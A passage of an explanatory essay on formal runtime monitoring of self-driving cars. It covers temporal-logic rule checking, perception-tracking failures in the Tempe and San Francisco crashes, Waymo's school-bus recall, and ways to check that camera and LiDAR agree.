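| The car stops opposite the bus | yes | yes | no answer yet |
| The agent replies | yes | yes | no |
| The car drives past | no | yes | no |

With the values from the video, the car violates the rule when it starts to move. If the agent's answer is used instead, the signals count as off from the second row on, so the rule no longer requires the car to stay stopped and the drive satisfies it. An onboard monitor that relied on the agent's answer would have reported no violation. The formula is correct in both cases, but its result is reliable only if the predicate's values are accurate. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or explained in its preliminary account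 why the agent answered "No".

In a similar case in Atlanta, earlier on 22 September 2025, a Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then steered around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing the extended crossing arm near children who were getting off. NHTSA wrote in its notice of investigation that the car had "failed to remain stopped", which describes the rule well. Both drives would have met a requirement that cars stop for school buses, because each car did stop and only broke the rule afterwards.

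### From pixels to predicates

A monitor needs a value for "active" at every moment, but the car's cameras provide only pixels. Software has to find the bus and work out whether its stop arm is out and its lights are flashing. Detecting flashing takes several frames, because a single image may show a flashing lamp while it is off. Much of the work on driving rules in temporal logic assumes that these values are already available.

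One way to compute a predicate is to query a scene graph, a network that describes one moment of a drive. Its nodes represent things such as the ego vehicle, other vehicles, lanes and traffic lights, and can have attributes such as a light's colour. Its edges represent relations between nodes, such as "is in" or "too close to". To find out whether the ego vehicle is too close to anything, a program collects all nodes reached by a "too close to" edge from the ego vehicle and checks whether there is at least one.

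An earlier system, Scene Graph Safety Monitoring, feeds such answers into linear temporal logic, which counts steps instead of seconds. It turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state at each step and enters a dead end once no later steps could satisfy the formula. The method doesn't track which vehicle is which from one step to the next. *Scene Flow Specifications*, a 2025 paper presented at the software engineering conference FSE, shows this with a Virginia rule against following another vehicle too closely. If "following" means being too close at two steps in a row, a car that is too close to a van at one step, changes lanes and is too close to another car at the next would be flagged for a violation, although it followed neither vehicle.

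The paper addresses this with SceneFlow, a language in which a formula can use a variable to refer to the same object throughout. The formula becomes "for every vehicle e, the car is never too close to e at two steps in a row". The monitor runs a separate copy of the automaton for each vehicle. The copy for the van records "too close" at the first step and "not too close" at the second, then ends without a violation. The copy for the other car starts at the second step and waits for the third.

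A rule for junctions needs variables for two vehicles and the junction where they meet. If one vehicle is already at the junction when another arrives at a stop sign there, the later one must not enter until the earlier one has left. SceneFlow writes this with the ordinary "until". But it reports a violation only when an automaton reaches its dead end, and it discards unfinished automata when the log ends. A vehicle still waiting at that point therefore doesn't count as a violator, which has much the same effect as the weak "until".

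To find out how much this adds, the researchers went through all 207 sections of the chapter of Virginia's code that regulates traffic. They judged 114 of them relevant to autonomous vehicles, leaving out, for example, one that limits drivers to thirteen hours at the wheel in any 24. The earlier system can fully express 87 of the 114, and SceneFlow can fully express 110, or 96%. Several of the additional rules decide who goes first, including five of the twelve sections on right of way. The 96% is the researchers' own judgement of what the language could express. The paper prints formulas for eight rules, and some of these need numbers that the law does not give.

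The researchers then monitored three research driving systems in 30 test runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. The cars under test failed to yield at junctions 34 times and ended up in the wrong lane after a junction nine times. Other simulated vehicles failed to yield 69 times. Nobody had designed the three systems to follow these rules, so the counts are better evidence of what the monitor can find than of how good the systems are. For two of the rules, the researchers had to tighten the limits to get any violations. For example, no car overtook a bicycle with less than 2 metres between their centres, so they raised the minimum to 7 metres.

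Some violations depended on how the researchers had defined a predicate. In a recorded scenario at a busy T-junction, the monitor found three cases in which a vehicle failed to wait its turn. All three arose because a vehicle had stopped several metres behind the stop line, so it did not count as being at the junction and was never given a place in the order. It is at least debatable whether a human observer would call these violations.

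The amount of computation depends on how many objects are in the scene. Checking every assignment of objects to variables would have required around 10^28000 automata for one rule with three variables. The researchers reduced this to around 10^8 by considering only objects of the right type and delaying each assignment until it mattered. They allowed half a second per frame to check all the rules for the ego vehicle. When the rules ran in parallel, 95% of frames took 0.21 s or less, 0.37% missed the limit, and the slowest took 13.46 s. When the rules ran one after another, 4.12% missed the limit. These times are workable for analysing logs but less reassuring during a drive, since a car at 25 mph covers 5.6 metres in half a second, and a crowded scene is both slow to check and a bad place for the monitor to fall behind. The times also exclude building the graph.

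That work is the hardest part of the problem, and the experiments did not include it. The graphs came from the simulator's ground truth, so every object had the correct class, position and identity. On a real road, the software must also decide which facts to keep about an object hidden by another vehicle. SceneFlow keeps hidden objects in the graph but distinguishes facts that last, such as which lanes merge, from facts that can change, such as the colour of a light. The state of a bus's stop arm can change, but if the software drops the "arm out" attribute when a truck blocks the view, "active" becomes false and the bus rule no longer keeps the car stopped. For this rule, it would be safer to assume that the arm is still out until the car detects that it has been retracted.

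Toledo's University of Virginia dissertation, *SD4AS* (2025), addresses the missing step by using models that process both images and text to build scene graphs directly from camera images. Toledo also fine-tuned two driving systems by treating rule violations as training errors, which reduced their infractions. A separate mechanism, which adjusts the car's control commands when a violation is imminent, reduced infractions in three systems. Using cameras makes the approach usable outside a simulator, but it also brings back the problem from Austin. If the graph shows the stop arm folded when it is out, the monitor will miss the violation and the mechanism won't adjust the car's commands.

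### Vague laws and conflicting rules

Much of traffic law is arguably too vague to turn into formulas. For example, Virginia's ban on reckless driving, section 46.2-864, covers driving at a speed or in a manner that endangers people or their belongings. All driving endangers people to some extent, so a formula would need a way to compute the danger and a threshold for how much is too much. Replacing the section with a list of forbidden manoeuvres would defeat its purpose, which is to cover dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions. *Scene Flow Specifications* lists the section among four that no logic could readily express.

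Other rules are vague in a more manageable way. Virginia's rule on following distance forbids driving closer than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speeds, the traffic and the state of the road. The minimum distance in RSS is one definition of too close, but someone must still decide how long a car has to stay too close before it counts as following. The SceneFlow paper tried 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. It called the shorter limit unreasonably strict, and no vehicle broke the longer one. A report that a car obeyed the rule therefore means little without the distance and time limits used.

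I think the objection shows that formulas cannot replace the law, since a car may satisfy every formula and still drive recklessly. It is a weak objection to using formulas as checks, because a violation of the bus rule needs an explanation if the predicates are correct.

Exceptions and conflicts between rules are a bigger practical difficulty. In one simulated scenario, an ambulance runs a stop sign and goes ahead of the ego vehicle, which had reached the junction first. The monitor correctly reports that the ego vehicle yielded to an emergency vehicle, but it also flags the ambulance for jumping the queue. The queuing rule could include an exception for emergency vehicles, but with a hundred rules, such exceptions multiply quickly.

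Censi and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. In a rulebook, each rule scores every possible trace by how badly it violates the rule, and some rules rank above others. One trace is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The ranking can leave two rules unordered when nobody has agreed which matters more.

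Rules can also be broken temporarily. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tumova and colleagues (2013) consider cases where a robot cannot reach its goal without breaking a rule. Their algorithm finds a motion that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for as short a time as possible. This suits a car that has to cross the centre line to pass a broken-down lorry. The order of the rules matters a great deal because it determines which ones the car will break.

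Waymo's cars had such an ordering problem in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed for a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles, explains the problem. The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Sometimes, while a car was waiting for a bus, the software determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. In rulebook terms, the software ranked a possible, temporary obstruction as worse than breaking the bus rule.

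The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. According to Waymo, the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions caused the software to classify the car as being in the way. So a change to one predicate exposed an existing bad ranking. Testing each component separately could easily miss this, but checking the bus rule would catch it in any drive where "active" had the right value.

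On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished updating its cars to stop them prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped. It linked 12 citations to the fault. The school districts' counts were higher, but they included all illegal passes, whatever the cause. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email NHTSA sent to Waymo a week after the update, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents in Austin and asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. By 5 December the count was 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*.

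On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

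Most of the violations came after the update, but their rate could still have been much lower than before, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period after the update had lasted almost a year. A fair comparison would need the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period. The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, and the January case in Austin suggests one reason. If the car drove on because the agent had told it that the signals were off, no change to the ranking could have stopped it, because the software would no longer have treated the bus as one to wait for.

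## Detecting the same person from frame to frame

The bus rule depends on a few facts about one large vehicle. Protecting a pedestrian is harder, because a car can predict where she is going only if its software recognises her as the same person for several seconds. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, and it continued to detect her until the impact.

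### The Tempe crash

The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Its human operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's final report reconstructs how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go. The classification "other" means an unknown object.

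| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
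| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which in this case would have shown it moving steadily across the road.

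Losing the woman's earlier positions was only one of the software's faults. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, her class had stayed the same just long enough for the software to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along her lane, because vehicles and bicycles normally do. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, but it never classed her as one.

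According to the NTSB, full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had begun no later than 3.5 seconds after the first detection, about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 22 metres away and doing 43 mph. The brakes could slow the car at 0.92 g on that road, so stopping would have taken about 21 metres if they had reached full force instantly.

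The software did not brake that hard. Uber had limited it to 7 m/s², let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, and suppressed emergency braking for the first second in case the alarm was false. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Without the one-second suppression, but with the other two limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Most of the chance to save her had already been lost during the four seconds when the software was detecting her but predicting the wrong path.

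After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the time of the original impact. Because the simulation included all the changes together, it doesn't show how much each one helped.

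### Losing a person who is still there

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a different failure. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the technical causes in a review that Cruise published in January 2024. It found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and that the car was designed to pull over after such a collision. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

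A monitor that relied on the taxi's own list of objects would not have flagged pulling over as unsafe, because the list contained no person near the car. The missing requirement is that if a person disappears from the list while right next to the car, the software should assume she is still there until the sensors show that the space is empty. This is the same principle as assuming that a school bus's stop arm is still out while a truck blocks the view.

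### Why average accuracy hides these failures

A test that only counted detections would have given the Tempe software a nearly perfect score. A test that also required the right class would have given it zero, the same score as if it had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout. Neither test would have measured how often the class changed, although the software lost the woman's earlier positions with each change.

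An average miss rate also doesn't show whether the misses came in a row. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph has a camera that takes ten frames per second. A pedestrian is in view for ten seconds, and the software misses her in ten of the 100 frames.

| | Ten scattered misses | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection | 90% | 90% |
| Longest run of misses | 1 frame | 10 frames |
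| Distance driven during that run | 1.3 m | 13.4 m |

A tracker that continues a track for three frames without a detection would bridge every gap in the first case, but in the second case it would lose track of the pedestrian for most of a second.

Scores for tracking software can have the same weakness. MOTA, a common one, adds up the misses, the false detections and the times an object's identifier changes, divides the sum by the total number of real objects, counted again in each frame, and subtracts the result from 1. Ten misses lower this score by the same amount whether or not they are consecutive, unless the pedestrian comes back under a new identifier.

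How common long runs are depends on whether one miss makes the next more likely. Suppose the software misses 5% of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of five misses in a row, starting at a given frame, is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million.

If a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, the probability is

0.05 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

That is about 65,000 times as high, with the same average accuracy. With pedestrians continuously in view at ten frames per second, a run of at least five misses would begin about once every four days in the first case and once every 24 seconds in the second.

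The 80% figure is only an illustration, but misses in consecutive frames are almost certainly dependent. The next frame comes at most a tenth of a second later, so whatever caused the first miss, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, is usually still there. Engineers can estimate the actual figure by counting how often one miss follows another in labelled recordings. A single figure is still a simplification, because the software may detect one person in every frame and another hardly at all.

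A requirement on sequences is more sensitive to clustered misses than a requirement on the average miss rate. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described earlier, must miss a pedestrian no more than once in 99% of five-image sequences. With a 5% miss rate, 2.3% of sequences would contain two or more misses if the frames were independent, and 6.4% would if a miss were followed by another 80% of the time. Both figures exceed the 1% limit, so software that meets a 95% accuracy target would fail this requirement.

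### Rules that follow an object

Rules about one person across many frames need variables that follow an object, like those in SceneFlow. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced such variables for the output of perception software, in a language called Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL). Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended TQTL into Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL).

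Both logics work on a stream of data-objects. Each frame in the stream has a time stamp and a list of objects, each with an identifier, a class, a confidence score and a box. A formula can use ∀ to mean "every object in the frame" and ∃ to mean "at least one object in the frame".

A formula can store a frame to compare it with later ones. The expression ∀a@x means "for every object a in the current frame, with this frame stored as x". Later in the formula, a still has the class, score and box it had at frame x. A second variable, b, stands for an object in a later frame, and b = a means that the two have the same identifier. If F is the number of the current frame, F − x is the number of frames since x. A similar expression gives the number of seconds since x.

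STPL also treats each box as a set of points, so its formulas can refer to the overlap, union or area of boxes, which TQTL formulas cannot do. Engineers can use these operations to require that an object does not jump across the picture between frames. For example, a car's box might have to overlap its earlier box by at least 10% for the next three frames. The boxes can be three-dimensional, which allows rules about the LiDAR points inside them.

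The rule that the Tempe software broke is one of the simplest. Let C(a) be the class of a, with 0 for an object that has no class yet, and let □ stand for "always". The rule that a classified object keeps its class is

□ ∀a@x. (if C(a) > 0, then □ ∀b. (if F − x ≥ 1 and b = a, then C(b) = C(a))).

Once the software has given an object a class, any object with the same identifier in any later frame must have the same class. Software that never detects anyone also satisfies this safety property, so the property needs a second rule for missed detections.

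Hekmatnejad and colleagues add a second part for objects that start without a class. The English version gives the software one second to assign a class, which the object must then keep until it disappears. But the formula requires an object with that identifier and some class to exist in every frame from then on. A pedestrian who first appears without a class, receives one in time and then leaves the picture would therefore violate the formula, although she satisfies the English version. The formula should require the object to have a class only in later frames where it appears, a solution similar to the weak "until" in the bus rule.

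### Six frames from KITTI

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried their rules on six consecutive frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset recorded in Germany. A neural network called SqueezeDet supplied the classes, scores and boxes, and the researchers assigned the identifiers by hand. They assumed 25 frames per second, so the clip lasts a fifth of a second. This is the record of object 2:

| Frame | Class | Score | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
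|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479 and 690 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493 and 699 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511 and 724 |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493 and 705 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551 and 658 |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506 and 695 |

Object 2 is a cyclist in frame 1 and a pedestrian in frame 2, so the clip violates the class rule after 0.08 seconds. The class then changes three more times.

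The boxes suggest these changes have two causes. In frame 2, the box is about as wide as before and shares 76% of its area with the box in frame 1 (the overlap divided by the combined area), so the network probably gave the same thing a new class. In frame 4, the box is half as wide. It shares 43% of its area with object 2's previous box but 82% with the previous box of object 3, a pedestrian.

Frame 4 therefore probably contains object 3 under the wrong number, while the network missed the cyclist. If so, two of the four class changes come from numbering mistakes. In the frames that contain both boxes, the pedestrian's lies entirely inside the cyclist's, so the network may have been detecting one rider twice, once with the bicycle and once without. The researchers note that some objects in the clip are not tracked correctly.

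Another rule requires every new object to be present in the next two frames. Object 4, a pedestrian on the right of the picture, breaks it by disappearing after frame 0. But a box in nearly the same place is numbered object 3 in frame 1, so the pedestrian had only been given a new number. Object 5, also a pedestrian on the right, appears in frame 3 with a score of 0.76 and is absent from frames 4 and 5. No other box appears in its place, so either the detector missed the pedestrian or the pedestrian left the view. The monitor reports the same violation for both objects, so somebody has to look at the images to find out which one matters.

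Results can also depend on a threshold. One rule requires any pedestrian with a score above 0.8 to keep a score above 0.7 for the next second. The clip satisfies this rule because its highest pedestrian score is exactly 0.80, so the rule applies to no one in it. With a threshold of 0.79, the clip would fail, because the object with that pedestrian's ID number is a cyclist one frame later.

### When something vanishes

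The most useful of these rules for finding misses applies when the software detects an object confidently and then loses it in the next frame. If the object was not near the edge of the picture, another object must have hidden it. STPL checks this by testing whether another object's box overlaps the box of the vanished object, either in the same frame or from one frame to the next.

This check needs only the software's own output, not ground truth about where a person really was. A person cannot disappear from an empty stretch of road, so if one disappears from the output, a monitor can report a probable miss.

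Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the rule to the human labels of KITTI's 21 tracking sequences and found that annotators had used the label "largely occluded" inconsistently at least once in 17 of them. In one sequence of 390 images, the monitor flagged three where a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame. The check took less than two seconds. Most of the labels may still be correct, but the results show that a simple rule can find errors in data that researchers use to train and score perception software.

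The rule has two gaps. The first is that overlapping boxes do not show which object is in front. If the software misses a woman standing in front of a parked van, the van's box overlaps hers, so the miss passes as if the van were hiding her, although it is behind her. On a crowded street, many misses would pass for this reason. To close this gap, the monitor needs distances, which LiDAR can supply.

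The other gap is the exemption for objects near the edge of the picture. This makes sense for people who walk out of view, but someone who falls directly in front of the car may also be near the edge when she disappears. The San Francisco crash shows why the rule needs to be stricter when the system stops detecting a person beside the car than when it stops detecting one at the far side of the street.

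A similar check can work backwards in time. One STPL rule requires that a car approaching in the ego vehicle's path was already present, further away, in the previous frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found a car in the nuScenes labels that broke this rule. It was visible in the earlier camera image, but the annotators had not labelled it because no LiDAR points had landed on it. Such a rule detects a miss only after it has happened, so the method is better suited to recordings than to a moving car.

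### What the checks cost

Checking arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, so no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from formulas that nest one freeze inside another and compare the two frozen moments.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore identify a fragment in which no variable from one frozen moment appears within the scope of another. The class rule is in this fragment because it freezes only one frame. The rule that an object which leaves on the right may, within the next second, come back only from the right is outside the fragment, because their formula for it compares two frozen frames.

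For rules in the fragment that do not use box operations, the worst-case running time grows in proportion to

nᵏ × V × L × N².

Here n is the largest number of objects in a frame, k the number of object variables in use at once, V the number of frozen moments, L the length of the formula and N the number of frames. The N² arises because the monitor compares each frame with all later ones. For a fixed k the complexity is polynomial, but it rises steeply with k. With 20 objects and three variables, the monitor has to check 8,000 combinations at each step.

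The rule about vanishing objects has three object variables. On a laptop, checking it on 25 frames took 0.06 seconds with up to 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with up to 40. Checking 200 frames with up to 24 objects each took 47 seconds. At 25 frames per second, 200 frames cover 8 seconds of driving, so the check is practical for recordings but much too slow for a moving car. A simpler rule that only requires all objects to stay inside a given rectangle took 0.008 seconds on the same number of frames. The researchers expect live monitoring to be feasible for rules that look only a short time ahead or back.

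### Simpler checks

Many engineers would rather write a few lines of ordinary code than a formula with frozen variables. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) develops this code-based approach. A model assertion is a small function that examines a model's inputs and outputs and flags results that are probably wrong. The flicker assertion flags an object that appears, disappears and reappears within a short time, and another kind flags an object whose class changes too often.

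These assertions find errors that a confidence score would not reveal, because a network can be very confident before and after the frame in which it misses someone. Kang and colleagues also trained on the flagged frames, for example by filling in the missing box automatically. They reported relative improvements in model quality of up to 46%.

The flicker check takes little computation because it uses only a short window, but it catches a disappearance only if the object comes back. It therefore misses the most dangerous case, in which the software loses a person for good. The rule about vanishing objects covers this case because it requires an explanation as soon as the person is missing.

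Another option is to search a recording for patterns. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) adapts the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. Each letter of the pattern becomes a condition on one frame, such as "contains a pedestrian" or "contains a car whose box overlaps a cyclist's". The usual operators combine these conditions into sequences, alternatives and repetitions. A pattern for flicker would be a frame with a pedestrian, then one or more frames without one, then a frame with a pedestrian again.

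Anderson and colleagues report finding more than 20,000 matches in 296 milliseconds. The search is this fast partly because it can use established algorithms for searching text. In exchange, a variable in their language refers only to an object within a single frame, so a search for a car in three consecutive frames finds any three frames that each contain a car, even if it is a different car each time. For the same reason, the flicker pattern works when there is one pedestrian in view, but if a second pedestrian stands on the pavement throughout, every frame contains a pedestrian, and the search finds nothing even if the software repeatedly fails to detect the one in the road.

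A fast search can pick out the few seconds of a long recording that contain, say, a pedestrian close to the car, and a slower STPL check can then follow each person through those seconds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues plan to combine the two languages this way.

### Identifiers, smoothing and corrections

The class rule can miss a change of class if the object's identifier changes too. The Tempe software treated the woman as a new object after each change of class. If it also gave her a new identifier each time, it would not have violated the class rule, because each identifier kept a single class. Software is less likely to satisfy a set of rules by accident than any single rule. In this case, the rule about vanishing objects could have caught the restarts, because the old object disappeared from an open road with nothing to hide it.

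For trackers with unreliable identifiers, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects by position instead. Two boxes in different frames count as the same object if they overlap and have the same class. This works if the frame rate is high enough, but it can't be used to check whether an object's class has changed, because it only matches boxes of the same class. Matching by overlap alone would pair the KITTI cyclist with the pedestrian box inside the cyclist's box, and the monitor would report a class change that never happened.

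Developers can also remove most violations by smoothing the output, for example by reporting the class that won the most votes over the last five frames. A single inconsistent frame then has no effect, but a correct change has to appear in three frames before it is reported. At ten frames per second this adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres. The response time ρ has to include this delay, so smoother output requires a larger safe distance or a lower speed.

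Smoothing would not necessarily have helped in Tempe. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, the software alternated between classifying the woman as "vehicle" and "other". A vote might have settled on "vehicle", and the software would then have steadily predicted that she was travelling along the next lane, which would have satisfied the class rule but been wrong. After the crash, Uber's software kept an object's earlier positions whatever its class. This addresses the problem more directly, because it is very useful for a planner to know that something is moving steadily into the car's lane.

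The strict rule also forbids correct changes of class. A distant pedestrian may cover only a few pixels, and software that first classes her as a cyclist should correct the error as she gets closer. Sometimes the person's class really does change, as when a cyclist gets off and pushes the bicycle. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a weaker rule that requires the right class in at least four frames out of five. Engineers could also allow changes during the first second after a detection and forbid them afterwards.

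If the tracker had kept one identifier for the woman in Tempe, this last version would have reported a violation 4.2 seconds before the impact, about two seconds before the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car. The violation would still be a poor reason to brake, because Uber had suppressed emergency braking out of worry about false alarms, and braking at every late change of class would probably cause many more false alarms.

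The rule is more useful for checking recorded drives. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and their operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks. Searching those recordings for people whose class kept changing or whose tracks kept restarting would have required no ground truth and might well have exposed the fault before the crash.

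## What it means for camera and LiDAR to agree

LiDAR distances can show things that flat boxes in a camera image cannot, such as whether a van is in front of a missing woman or behind her. LiDAR data can also conflict with camera data, and a monitor can detect these conflicts during a drive without knowing the ground truth. To do this, it needs a definition of cross-sensor consistency, which means that two sensors' data about the same scene agree within stated tolerances of space and time.

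Agreement between camera and LiDAR has four common definitions. Engineers can compare LiDAR points with pixels, camera detections with LiDAR detections, a detected box with the LiDAR points inside it, or the difference between two position estimates with the errors claimed for them. The sensors can agree under one definition and disagree under another.

### Laser points and pixels

To compare a LiDAR point p with an image, software converts it to the camera's coordinates and projects it onto the picture:

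(X, Y, Z) = Rp + t, u = fX/Z + u₀, v = fY/Z + v₀.

The rotation R and the shift t describe the camera's orientation and position relative to the LiDAR, f is the focal length in pixels, and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. Engineers find these values by calibration. Z is the point's distance in front of the camera. The sensors agree about a point on an object if (u, v) is within a few pixels of where that part of the object appears in the image.

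A small error in R is enough to spoil the match. If the calibration is off by 0.5° in yaw (rotation to the left or right), a point 20 metres away shifts sideways by

20 × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.17 metres.

At 50 metres the shift is 0.44 metres, nearly the width of a person. For a camera with f = 1,250, the shift in the picture is about 11 pixels at any distance. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers about 62 pixels at 10 metres, so most of her points still land on her. At 50 metres she covers only about 12 pixels, and nearly all of her points miss her. An error in t, by contrast, shifts nearby points more than distant ones in the picture. A camera mounted 2 centimetres out of place moves a point by 5 pixels at 5 metres but by only half a pixel at 50.

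In *Towards Consistent Object Detection via LiDAR-Camera Synergy*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2024) altered the calibration of KITTI recordings and projected a LiDAR detector's boxes into the images. With the original calibration, the projected boxes for cars scored 78.5 out of 100. Random shifts lowered the score only to 77.9, but random rotations lowered it to 29.3. They report a variance of 0.01 for the rotation noise, with angles in degrees. A typical error would then be 0.1°, which would move a box in a KITTI image by little more than a pixel, so the rotations were probably larger than stated.

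Poor calibration also occurs outside such experiments. DAIR-V2X is a public dataset that includes recordings from roadside sensors. Projected car boxes scored 17.5 on it, which Luo and colleagues blame on its imprecise calibration. A network that also searched the image scored 56.1.

A good match between LiDAR points and camera pixels is only weak evidence that the measured distance is correct. Suppose the LiDAR sits half a metre above the camera and measures an object at 21 metres when it is really at 20. The error moves the projected point by only 1.5 pixels, but the car may need that metre to stop in time.

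A LiDAR point can also be projected onto the correct pixel but belong to a different object from the one the camera sees there. For example, a camera is mounted at 1.5 metres and a LiDAR at 2 metres. A woman 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres away, with a wall 10 metres behind her. The LiDAR reaches over her head to the part of the wall above 1.4 metres, but in the camera's image her head hides the wall up to 1.9 metres. LiDAR points from the wall between those two heights therefore land on her head in the image, and software that ignores their distance would treat them as LiDAR evidence of a person.

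### Camera detections and LiDAR detections

Comparing objects avoids some of this sensitivity. Let C be the boxes that the camera software detects, and L the LiDAR software's boxes after projection into the image. IoU(c, l) is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With a threshold θ, the two lists agree if

for every c in C, some l in L has IoU(c, l) ≥ θ, and for every l in L, some c in C has IoU(c, l) ≥ θ.

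The first half exposes a pedestrian whom only the camera software detects, and the second half exposes one whom only the LiDAR software detects.

One of Kang and colleagues' model assertions, "agree", performs such a check. It took 11 lines of code, or 28 with its helper functions. The sample code in the paper counts the LiDAR boxes that overlap no camera box. This covers only the second half of the definition, with the lowest possible threshold, so it would never flag a pedestrian that only the camera detected.

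Kang and colleagues ran the assertion on vehicles in nuScenes and inspected 50 randomly chosen cases that it had flagged. In 98% of them, at least one network had made a mistake. This is limited evidence that the assertion works well, because the camera network made so many mistakes that almost any flagged case would contain one. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score from 0 to 100, was 10.6. The 98% figure also does not measure how many mistakes the assertion missed.

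They then used the LiDAR's boxes as training labels for the camera network, which raised its score to 14.1. This is an easy way to improve a weak detector, but it also makes the two lists agree more often, including where the LiDAR software is wrong.

The camera and LiDAR lists can satisfy both halves of the definition even when they contain different numbers of objects. If two people walk side by side, the LiDAR software may merge them into one wide box that overlaps both camera boxes. Pairing the boxes one to one solves this problem, because one of the camera boxes is then left without a match.

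Luo and colleagues propose a score for how well a system pairs its detections, called Consistency Precision:

CP = TCD/GT.

TCD (true consistent detections) is the number of 3D detections that belong to the same real object as their partners in the image, and GT is the number of real objects. Because the score requires ground truth, it can be used to rank systems on a labelled dataset but not to warn a car on the road. A person missed by both detectors counts as a failure under this score, whereas the matching rule above is still satisfied because the person is in neither list.

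The table compares two separate detectors, whose boxes a program matched afterwards, with a joint network.

| | Separate detectors | Joint network |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, KITTI | 66% | 75% |
| Pedestrians, KITTI | 22% | 50% |
| Bicycles, KITTI | 17% | 42% |
| Pedestrians, DAIR-V2X | 12% | 25% |

The joint network scores higher partly because it uses the LiDAR detections as starting points for its search of the image. This helps it locate one object in both kinds of data, but a LiDAR box in the wrong place can lead the image search there too. For a safety check, a match between two separate detectors is therefore stronger evidence, though it happens less often.

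Camera and LiDAR detectors can disagree about nearby objects as well as distant ones. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera-only and LiDAR-only detectors on about 400,000 labelled objects from three sets of sensors. Objects that only the camera detector found were most common 10 to 30 metres away, where there are fewer laser returns but the image is still sharp. A car travelling at 10 m/s has to decide whether to brake at about that distance.

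### Laser points inside the box

If camera software places a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, some laser pulses should have hit her, whether or not the LiDAR software recognised a person. An evidence rule checks this directly. With N(a) as the number of laser points inside the 3D box of object a, it reads

always, for every detected object a, N(a) ≥ N_min or a is occluded.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues state such a rule in STPL for cars driving to the left of the ego vehicle in the same direction. They illustrate it with a nuScenes scene in which one car hides another for two frames. The hidden car still has a box, although the box contains no laser points and no camera shows the car. A good tracker should keep a box for a hidden car, so the rule needs an exception for occlusion.

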